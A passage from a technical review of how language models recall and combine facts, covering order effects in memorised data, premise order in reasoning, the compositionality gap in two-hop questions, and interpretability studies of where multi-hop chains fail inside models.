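Success with chain of thought is ambiguous for the same reason. It cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two, but a model that can write before answering could list some bands and check each one in the direction it learned. The difficulty with rare facts could also come from either a missing fact or a failed recall, since a model may have read a rare fact in only one order and never stored its reverse.

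For facts that a model has read in only one order, the evidence better supports a missing entry than a failed recall, because the training experiments suggest that models store the two directions separately. For WikiProfile the question is open, since outsiders don't know in which orders these models read the facts. Calderon and colleagues are right that a model that names Paterson from the band has the fact in some form, but it may still be unable to name the band from Paterson, however well it searches its memory. If the reverse entry is missing, the model will need training to predict the band from Paterson before it can answer directly, and chain of thought can at best reach the band indirectly.

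A tester with access to token probabilities could calculate D, the comparison from the two-direction test, for only the first token of the reverse answer, with no options in the prompt and no chain of thought. The model would not yet have any part of the band's name from which to start a forward lookup, so a clearly positive average D over many facts would suggest some link in the reverse direction. This works only if the questions contain no other clues to the band, and this question gives one by mentioning Friends Again.

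## How the order of statements and answers affects recall

Even when a question follows the same order as the training text, a model can answer incorrectly because it has to start partway through something it memorised as a whole. For example, it may state a person's full date of birth correctly but get the year wrong when asked only for the year.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in *Physics of Language Models*, using invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had six sentences, one for each of the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on October 2, 1996, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models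 had therefore practised every type of question and read about everyone in the test.

When each person had five biographies, with varied wording and the sentences in random order, the model gave the full date of birth correctly almost 100% of the time, but the day of the month alone only 82.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li report that accuracy on the year alone could be poor even when a model gave full dates perfectly.

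The factorization argument explains why. The biographies write dates in the American order, so for a person a, training fits the month m, the day d and the year y as

p(m, d, y | a) = p(m | a) · p(d | a, m) · p(y | a, m, d)

Answering a question about the year alone requires p(y | a), but the model has only learned to predict the year when the month and day are already in the text. As with reverse questions, it could in principle calculate p(y | a), but ordinary training doesn't teach it to. If it writes "October 2" first, it can use the prediction it learned.

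### Two facts in one answer

Allen-Zhu and Li also asked for two facts at once, in either order. If the model could recall each fact easily, it could usually recall both. The exception was the company and its city, because the company determines the city. For example, everyone at Meta works in Menlo Park. When all the biographies named the company before the city, the model was almost always right if it gave the company first, but its accuracy dropped sharply if it had to give the city first. When the sentences were shuffled in training, the model was nearly perfect in both orders.

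The fixed order probably let the model learn the city from the company. There were only 263 companies, so learning where each one is based takes much less memory than learning a city for each of 100,000 people. A model that has done this has no direct link from Anya to Menlo Park, but it can look up the city once it has written "Meta Platforms".

When the model outputs the correct company and then the correct city, the city is therefore weak evidence that the model can recall it from the person's name. A correct city on its own can also be a guess, since 13.7% of the companies were in New York and a model that always output "New York" would be right that often.

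Writing a fact out first also helps when the question is about a property of that fact. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, a model that answered directly was right 75.9% of the time about whether a person's birth month was even-numbered, while a model trained to write the month first was right 94.2% of the time. The gap was much larger when the question was which of two people's subjects ranked higher in a made-up ranking of 100 subjects. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, direct answers were right 53.9% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 99.6% when the model wrote both subjects first.

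### Starting in the middle of a passage

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, describe the same problem in longer texts with two terms from computing. Sequential access means reading a memory from the start, and random access means going straight to any point in it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to memorise Wikipedia passages, each labelled with a title or a number, then tested it on 40 passages it had memorised but never practised reciting.

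Given a passage's number, the model recited 95% of the passages exactly. Given a title and asked for one particular sentence, it was right only 34.5% of the time, and most of its successes were first sentences. The rest of the results for single sentences show what helped:

| Condition | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Sentence requested directly | 34.5% |
| Passage supplied in the prompt | 97.0% |
| Model recites the whole passage first | 98.5% |
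| Training includes extra copies, each starting with a different sentence | 100% |
| Training includes as many extra copies, all in the original order | 23.5% |

The model had stored the later sentences, since it could produce them by reciting the passage. Once they were in the text, it could attend directly to the right one. Training on rearranged copies also worked, but it only gives the model more places to start, much as training on reversed text adds a second direction. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the model still doesn't gain random access.

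Recitation also helped with ordinary questions about the passages. Given the right title, the model answered 26.7% of questions correctly when it replied directly and 59.7% when it recited the passage first, compared with 73.7% for a model that had the passage in its prompt. With the wrong title, reciting first lowered accuracy from 20.7% to 16.0%. The researchers saw similar difficulties in models with up to 7 billion parameters. However, all of these models had memorised the passages through fine-tuning, so the effect sizes may not carry over to text learned in pretraining.

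Numbering the parts of a text can help a model recall them out of order. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, GPT-4 correctly gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous one only 0.8% of the time. But it could find the Bible verse before a given verse by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number.

### Reciting before answering

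Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already proposed recitation as a general way to answer questions in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*. Their example is the tenth decimal of π, which is 5. This fact is rarely stated on its own, but the digits are often written in order, so a student can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the last one. Listing nine kings of Nepal to reach the tenth works the same way.

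The recitation method uses a few examples in the prompt to show the model how to write a relevant passage, called a recitation, and then answer from it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 62B from 25.8% to 28.7%, and OpenAI's Codex from 31.5% to 35.8%. Some of this gain may come from voting, because the method took the most common answer from 20 sampled recitations, while the baseline answered directly without voting. HotpotQA, whose questions need information from more than one document, allows a fairer comparison. PaLM scored 20.5% when answering directly, 23.7% with 20 sampled chains of thought and 26.5% with 20 sampled recitations.

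### When the facts are in the prompt

In the cases so far, the model had to recall facts from its weights. Order can also matter when the prompt supplies every fact, but for a different reason. The model can attend to every statement but may still use them in the wrong order or overlook one it needs.

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rule order using logic puzzles made of nonsense words. A puzzle might state that Alice is "ag" and give rules such as "If ag, then dax". The model had to prove a conclusion step by step, and a proof counted only if every step was valid. Each version of a puzzle had the same rules in a different order.

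To measure how far an order departs from the order of the proof, the researchers used Kendall's τ. Take every pair of rules, count those that appear in the same order as in the proof, subtract those that don't, and divide by the total number of pairs. Proof order gives τ = 1, and the exact reverse gives τ = −1. At τ = 0.5, about three quarters of the pairs are in proof order. With 12 rules, all of them needed, the percentages of correct proofs were:

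| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. The models tended to apply rules in the order given, and if the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes invented a fact to make it apply. GPT-4-turbo invented facts in 1.5% of its answers when the rules were in proof order and in 10% to 12.5% when they were in other orders.

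Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school maths problems without changing the answers, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. Unlike with the logic puzzles, they searched for orderings on which a model failed and used some of them in the test, so the drop probably overstates the effect of an ordinary shuffle.

### Programs that run backwards

In *The Curse of Verbalization* (2026), Zhou, Zou and colleagues looked for the same effect in Befunge, an obscure programming language in which symbols tell the computer to read left or right. They gave GPT-4o short one-line programs and asked it what each would print. GPT-4o did best on programs that ran only left to right, and much worse on those that started from the right end or changed direction several times.

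Programs with several turns are also more complicated, so the cleanest comparison is between programs that run only rightwards and only leftwards. Befunge prints the most recently stored character first, so a rightward program containing "foo" prints "oof", while a leftward one containing "bar" can print "ba", with the letters in their written order. GPT-4o did better on the rightward programs even though it had to reverse the letters, so the difficulty seems to come from following the program backwards.

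The researchers then rewrote maths problems so that the information appeared in the order a known solution used it. This raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, it made little difference to how often a majority of its answers to a problem were correct. The rewriting may have given away part of the solution, since the new order showed which piece of information to use first.

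A separate test compared 12 models on meaningless maths problems full of invented words. For each model, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the order of these words in the answer departed from their order in the problem:

flexibility = edit distance between the two orders / length of the longer one

Models with higher scores ranked better on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Scores had a correlation of −0.87 with coding rank and −0.85 with maths rank, where a lower number means a better rank. The researchers tested accuracy on Befunge programs only with GPT-4o, so these correlations do not cover it.

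The score is also a doubtful measure of reordering. If a problem mentions A, B and C, an answer that uses them in the order C, B, A scores 2/3, but so does an answer that mentions only A. A strong model that ignores irrelevant words would get a high score without reordering anything. Newer models also tend to be better at many things, so a correlation across 12 models can't show that flexible ordering makes a model reason better.

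### Newer models

Premise order now matters less on some simple tasks. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. But the test compared one random order with another, not with the order of a proof. The question also has a shortcut. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement can be enough to answer it.

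Wording affected accuracy more than position did. Replacing statements with their converses, such as "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was more than 99% accurate on both versions for lines of up to 1,024 people. For 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original statements and 65% on the rewritten ones, though a change in how the researchers chose which statements to rewrite may have contributed to the gap.

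Order still matters on harder problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that statement order significantly affected performance on every type of problem tested, although shuffling helped on one type. In that case, keeping related statements together seems to have led models to settle on the wrong structure too early. Word order within sentences can also matter. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged phrases in Hindi maths problems in ways the grammar allows, and the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 84.0% to 73.6%.

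Order matters much less once the reasoning is finished. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of completed chains of thought and found that models could still extract the answer almost as well. Doing so is much easier than solving a problem from shuffled premises, because the chain already contains the intermediate results.

A model can also give the same answer for every order while representing the orders differently internally. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) studied 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models that did better on shuffled lists of rules had more distinct internal representations of the different orders. This is only a correlation, and it weakened on longer chains of rules when Tao controlled for model size.

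These results concern supplied text, so they can't show whether newer models have better access to facts stored in their weights. The Nepal example and the remaining gap between direct and reverse questions in models such as GPT-5 suggest that order still affects recall. Neither tests whether a current model can give a birth year without the rest of the date, or start in the middle of a passage it has memorised.

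### Varying the entry point

A tester should therefore ask for different parts of the same fact, and ask for several facts in different orders. Here is a set of prompts for the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was born on March 23, 1882, in Erlangen:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. What is Emmy Noether's date of birth? | Recall of the whole date |
| 2. In what year was Emmy Noether born? Give only the year. | Starting at the end of the date |
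| 3. On what day of the month was Emmy Noether born? Give only the day. | Starting in the middle |
| 4. Give Emmy Noether's date of birth, then her birthplace. | Two facts in one order |
| 5. Give Emmy Noether's birthplace, then her date of birth. | The same facts in the other order |
| 6. Write out Emmy Noether's full date of birth, then give the year again on its own. | Whether recitation helps |
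| 7. Prompt 2 again, after several short biographies that include hers | Use of supplied text |

The tester should ask these questions as in the two-direction test, but with thinking mode off, since a model that thinks first can write out the whole date before answering prompt 2. People less famous than Noether would make better subjects, because many texts give only the year of her birth, and a model may have learned the year separately from the full date.

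If the model reliably passes prompts 1, 6 and 7 but fails prompt 2, it can recall the year as part of the date but can't recall it directly. If it also fails prompt 7, its failure on prompt 2 is weak evidence about recall.

For prompts 4 and 5, the tester should score the date and the birthplace separately. If the model gets the birthplace right only when it comes second, the date just before it may be helping. Prompt 5 is then better evidence of whether the model can recall the birthplace from her name alone.

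## Testing whether a model can chain facts without writing the steps

The questions about Emmy Noether all concern one person, but "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires two facts, one about a song and one about a singer. Models usually answer such questions correctly if they can first write the intermediate answer (here, "John Lennon"). If they have to answer immediately, they often fail, even when they can answer each half separately.

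### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure in 2022, the compositionality gap. As Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describe it, the gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer both of the single-hop questions. Only chains for which the model knows both facts should count, since a model that lacks one of them has nothing to combine:

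gap = 1 − (chains with both single answers and the two-hop answer right) / (chains with both single answers right)

In one experiment by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B correctly answered more than 99% of questions about the first fact, about 65% of those about the second, and about 20% of the two-hop questions. If the model could always combine two facts it knew, it would answer about 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%, of the two-hop questions. Its actual score of 20% is about 31% of that expected score, so the gap is about 69%.

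Multiplying the averages works here only because the first average is so close to 100%. Suppose a model scores 70% on each hop and 35% on the two-hop questions. It may know both facts for as few as 40% of the chains or as many as 70%, depending on how often its errors fall on the same chains. Even if all its correct two-hop answers come from chains where it knows both facts, the gap could be anywhere from 12.5% to 50%. A tester should therefore ask all three questions about every chain and count how often the model misses the two-hop question after getting both single-hop questions right.

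### Shortcuts and artificial failures

A small gap does not prove that a model chains facts. Pages about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so training may have linked the song directly to her, which would let the model answer without identifying Lennon. A model can also answer correctly by guessing, since "the United States" will often be right when a question asks which country a film's director comes from.

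Some questions that seem to need two lookups need only one. Greenblatt gives the example of asking on what day of the month the 17th US president was born. Writers introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th president so often that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, and then it only has to recall his birth date.

Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that memorised answers explain most, though not all, of models' success on real two-hop questions. Discarding every chain whose subject and answer appear together in the training data would control for this. But developers rarely publish that data, and searching a whole pretraining corpus reliably is difficult even with access.

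Invented facts avoid this problem, because no earlier text can have linked a made-up person to the answer. But a short round of fine-tuning may store facts in a less usable form than pretraining does, so a model that can chain real facts may fail on invented ones. Balesni and colleagues encountered both problems.

### Two invented facts

The researchers made up 693 chains of two facts about characters in a fictional saga. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts in every chain. The two facts always appeared in separate documents, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both directly and step by step, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models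 on the other 243 chains.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and answered most of the new two-hop questions when they could write the steps. When they had to name the city immediately, accuracy stayed at chance. The two open models never gave the correct city a higher probability than a random answer from the test set at any point in training, so they were not close to answering correctly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) called the first version of their paper *The Two-Hop Curse*, after the reversal curse. The later version has a milder title and puts more emphasis on when models succeed.

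A model may fail to chain two facts because its layers store them in the wrong order, with the second fact too early to use the result of the first lookup. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so this problem alone should leave accuracy at around 50%.

The researchers also tried to make Llama 3 8B store the facts in the right order across its 32 layers. They trained roughly the first 12 layers on the first facts, the next 12 on the second facts, and then all layers on two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice. The correct answers became slightly more probable, but accuracy did not improve. The staged training also damaged recall of the single facts, and the last stage could change any layer, so this is not a clean test of layer order. Still, the result suggests that putting the facts in order is not enough to make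 the model chain them.

Next they added a training objective to make the model identify the bridge entity. It pushed the layer-10 vector at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse" either to predict "Hay" or to resemble the model's input vector for "Hay". The model learned to do this for the training chains but not for new ones, and two-hop accuracy did not change.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because the bridge entity is an output in one fact and an input in the other. The model learns to produce "Hay" from "Russ is married to Hay", and it learns what to predict after reading "Hay" from "Hay was born in Showing". To answer a two-hop question, it must use the result of the first lookup as the input to the second, but nothing in training makes the two forms match. If the model writes the name, the output token becomes an input token and the problem disappears.

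Wang and Sun gave much the same explanation for the reversal curse. It remains speculation here. Training the vector to resemble the input form of "Hay" might have tested it, but the training didn't carry over to new chains, so the second lookup never received a suitable input.

Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions without written steps when both facts in a chain always appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of chaining than it seems. The researchers point out that a document that mentions Russ and then the city Showing trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. Putting the facts in separate documents was meant to prevent this shortcut.

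The model also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt gave, in random order, the facts for 11 chains, only one of which was relevant. Picking a city from the prompt at random would be right about 9% of the time, which is higher than the chance rate in the other tests.

### One invented fact and one real one

The 20% in the worked example comes from an experiment that combined invented facts with real ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 20 invented facts at a time, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model for a real attribute of the language, such as its creator, Martin Odersky. The experiment covered 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question.

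No text can have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky. In some of the sets, a model could get a little help from names, for example by guessing that somebody called Virtanen was born in Finland, but a surname gives no clue to a favourite programming language. The correct answers were also clearly more probable than random ones. This is good evidence that even a model with 8 billion parameters can sometimes chain two facts that it learned separately.

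Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes the difference. If fine-tuning simply stored facts in a form that pretrained facts could not connect to, combining a fine-tuned fact with a pretrained one should have failed too. Their idea about the bridge's two roles might explain it, but they have not tested it. Pretraining text mentions Scala very often, both as the answer to something and as the subject of further statements, which may have brought the two forms closer together, while Hay appeared in only two facts.

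### Training on combined facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse* and its successor, the models saw two-hop questions only during fine-tuning. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) included combined facts in pretraining in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 100,000 invented biographies, and gave each person one friend and one enemy. For one group of people, the training text also combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's closest friend. The people in the second group, along with their friends and enemies, appeared only in biographies that stated single facts.

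Without any combined texts, the models correctly answered about 97% of single-hop questions and 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine formats for the extra training text. The best format raised two-hop accuracy in the first group to 76%, even for people left out of the fine-tuning questions. In the second group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with all nine formats.

Sentences that never named the friend raised accuracy in the first group to 54%, while sentences that named the friend left it at 2%. A likely reason is that when the text names Zinedine's friend Thierry, the model can predict the birthday from Thierry's name without connecting it to Zinedine. If the text leaves out Thierry's name, the model can only learn to predict the birthday from Zinedine's name. It can then answer the two-hop question without working out who the friend is.

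Karmim and colleagues similarly conclude that the extra text creates associations for particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. Three-hop accuracy supports this conclusion, because it stayed at about 1% to 2% even in the first group. The 76% is therefore probably recall of a combined fact. They also conclude that a model must see combined facts in pretraining to be able to chain facts, which goes further than their evidence. The largest model they tested had 774 million parameters, and Hassan-Virtanen had never appeared in a combined text either.

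Small models can learn to chain facts without writing the steps if they have enough training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. We therefore expect larger models to learn two-hop chains well before four-hop chains.

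### Chains of real facts

Greenblatt's question about Tesla's age at death and radon comes from a dataset that links unrelated facts through numbers. Another question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Few texts connect technetium to that laureate in this way, so the model is unlikely to have learned a direct link between them. Each type of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The model must reply with the answer alone, and a reply with any words before the answer counts as wrong.

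Greenblatt tested each model with and without filler tokens, which were the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The numbers contain no information about the facts, but they give the model more positions to compute in before it must answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

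Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and the three-hop score was no better than guessing. Every model was at or near chance on four hops.

Most of these errors are failures to combine facts, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single lookups correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, scoring below 31% on two-hop questions, with a compositionality gap of more than two thirds. GPT-4 is an older model, and its low scores may be partly due to missing facts.

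The Gemini scores are less certain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the reply, limited the rest to 20 tokens and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The near-chance result on four hops is some evidence against this, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

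The choice of facts also affects the scores. On two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A two-hop score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its dataset.

Greenblatt also tested questions that need two independent facts, such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered that question correctly in all 128 attempts, and they scored 85.7% and 89.0% on a larger set of such sums. When Greenblatt asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The models can evidently retrieve two independent facts and add them, but they have much more trouble using the result to look up something else.

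### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's later models can do more multi-hop reasoning without writing the steps. In the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new questions. Subramani prompted the models to give the answer as their first token, and the API reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 replies from each model.

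Four of the questions extend the same chain. Each starts from a national capital whose international airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and then name the element with that atomic number.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
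| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when some facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. These questions do less to rule out shortcuts than Greenblatt's. Few airports are named after inventors, and most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model could skip the geography or guess among a handful of elements. But those shortcuts are equally available in all four rows. If Astra had relied on them, its accuracy would probably not have fallen from 100% to 20% as the chain grew longer.

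Subramani tentatively suggests that Astra does better because it is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token. A loop would let the early layers look up the next fact after a later layer has identified the bridge entity. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model and not to the loop. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

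### Facts supplied in the prompt

When the prompt contains both facts, the model doesn't have to recall either, so the test isolates the chaining. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models three sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987", then three such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Picking one of the three years at random would score 33.3%.

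The test covered base models, with no later training as assistants, that Allen-Zhu had trained from scratch on at least a trillion tokens. They had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. When given five birth years and asked directly for one, they were right at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop question, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better than guessing. They were right about 50% of the time, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences.

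The order of the sentences should have made this easier. By the time the model reads "Ann" in the sentence about Bob, her birth year is already in the text, and attention can bring it to that position. To answer the question about Bob, the model then only has to retrieve the year from there. The models still failed, which suggests that ordinary pretraining teaches this skill late. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples to the training data from an early stage.

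Larger models do far better. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 complete tables for each hop, such as every Nobel laureate in physics by year. When the problem and tables were repeated, it answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a lookup task with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. If that task supplies its facts in the prompt, as its name suggests, the perfect score is evidence about chaining rather than recall.

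Llama 3 8B's partial success with supplied facts is consistent with Allen-Zhu's results. Llama 3 8B is the same size as Allen-Zhu's largest models, but it was trained on roughly 15 times as much text and then trained further to follow instructions. Balesni and colleagues also tested for any accuracy above chance, and Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter transformers met that standard too.

### Why the results are compatible

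Chance accuracy in one study doesn't contradict 60% in another, because the same model may chain some facts and not others. Llama 3 8B scored at chance when both facts were invented and about 20% when the second fact came from pretraining, so its failure on two invented facts is weak evidence about how it handles real ones. Accuracy also varies between models. On the same kinds of two-hop questions about real facts, GPT-4 scored 9.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%.

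The result on pretraining exposure is harder to reconcile. Gemini 3 Pro's training data is very unlikely to include most of Greenblatt's combinations, so a model can chain facts without having been trained on each combination. But that data includes many texts about the number 86 and about radon, some of which use them as one step in a longer argument. In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, no combined text mentioned the people in the second group or their friends.

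The model may need exposure to the bridge entity in particular. Scala and 86 are familiar both as answers and as starting points, but Hay and the friends in the second group are not. Researchers could test this by adding many facts that use some invented bridge entities in both roles, keeping the two facts in the tested chain the same, and checking whether two-hop accuracy rises.

### Designing a test

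A tester measuring chaining should check each single fact in the direction the chain uses it. The Tesla question goes from the number 86 to the element, so the tester should ask "Which element has atomic number 86?" A model might fail that question even if it can answer "What is the atomic number of radon?" The chain would then fail because the model knows the fact in only one direction, and a tester who had asked only about radon would wrongly count the failure towards the compositionality gap.

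A tester can check for shortcuts by changing only the person in the question. Replacing Tesla with someone who died at 79 should change the answer from radon to gold. A model isn't using the first fact if it gives the same element for both people, or if it gives the right element when the question leaves out the person. New questions are better than published ones because later models may train on published answers, which is why Subramani left the solutions out of the LessWrong post.

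The tester should also ask the chained question with written reasoning allowed. If the model then succeeds, it can parse the question and recall both facts. If it still fails but answers a separate question about each fact correctly, the wording of the chained question may be the problem.

The tester should turn thinking off, check that the reply contains nothing before the answer, and report any filler or repetition added to the prompt. On Greenblatt's three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% without filler and 34% with it, so a claim that a model can't chain three facts may depend on whether the prompt included filler after the question.

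## Finding where a chain of facts breaks inside the model

A model can store both facts in a chain and still fail to combine them, because its layers run in a fixed order. To complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" without writing anything first, it must identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, before it reaches the layer whose weights link him to Yoko Ono. If it identifies him at layer 20 and those weights are at layer 12, it can't use them because layer 12 has already run.

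This depth constraint fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the number of layers a model needs grows linearly with the number of hops. It also suggests where to look when a chain fails. The model may never identify Lennon, may identify him too late, or may identify him in time but have no usable link to Ono in its upper layers.

### Looking for each lookup separately

Yang and colleagues tested the two lookups in Llama 2 models of three sizes, using 45,595 prompts that covered 52 types of chain. To test the first, they took a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Thriller" and changed the song to "Superstition". If the model works out who sings "Superstition", Stevie Wonder's name should become more prominent inside it. They used the logit lens at the end of the song title to measure how prominent the name's first token was.

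To test the second lookup, they nudged the vector at that position in the direction that made Stevie Wonder's name more prominent. They then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their measure of closeness was

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the output probabilities for the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts the other. The table shows how often each test gave the expected result at the best layer. Chance is 50% in both columns.

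| Parameters | Changing the song makes the singer more prominent | Making the singer more prominent brings the outputs closer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% |

Only the first lookup became more reliable in larger models, which may be why they still failed to combine facts they knew. But these tests count any change in the right direction, however small, and don't measure whether the model's answer was correct. They therefore provide stronger evidence that a two-step route exists than that it usually determines the answer. The route also depends on the subject matter. For prompts about the president of a country identified by its national anthem, both figures were above 80% in all three models.

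### Moving a late result to an earlier layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared chains that models got right with chains they got wrong even though they could recall each fact separately. They studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question a model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

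Researchers looked for the bridge entity with Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal vector into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. In Llama 3 8B, this recovered the bridge from the end of the song title in 46% of both successful and failed chains. But the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 of 32, on average, in successful chains and at layer 11.9 in failed ones. In the successful chains, the final answer first appeared at the last position in the prompt at around layer 13.5.

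These averages suggest that the model often still finds the bridge in failed chains, but later than in successful ones. Three of the other five models also showed this delay, while Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B found the bridge slightly earlier in failed chains.

If timing is the problem, giving the model a second run through its lower layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They recorded a vector from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector into a lower layer at the same position. This repaired between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position, with the best result in Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3 8B, it repaired 39% of failures at the end of the first hop and 47% at the last position.

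A failure counted as repaired if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 1 in 500 chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed on 63% of questions. This shows why the 66% needs a control, though it doesn't estimate how many repairs were luck, because real pairs are not independent. One control would be to insert vectors from unrelated prompts and count how often the right answer still appears.

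At the last position, the successful repairs mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the depth account is right. This is suggestive, but a change to a low layer also disturbs more of the later computation and so has more chances to alter the answer. Biran and colleagues point out that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work.

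### Why comparing facts is easier than chaining them

A model that finds the bridge early enough still needs the second fact in its upper layers. To study when upper layers contain such facts, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained 8-layer transformers from scratch in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. The training data covered 2,000 invented entities, with 20 facts about each. For 95% of the facts, the data also included many of the two-hop statements that follow from them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

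The models fitted their training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point they got at most 9.2% of new combinations right, even when the facts had already appeared in other combinations during training. With about 50 times as much training, accuracy on these new combinations became almost perfect, a late improvement known as grokking. For facts that had appeared only on their own, two-hop accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

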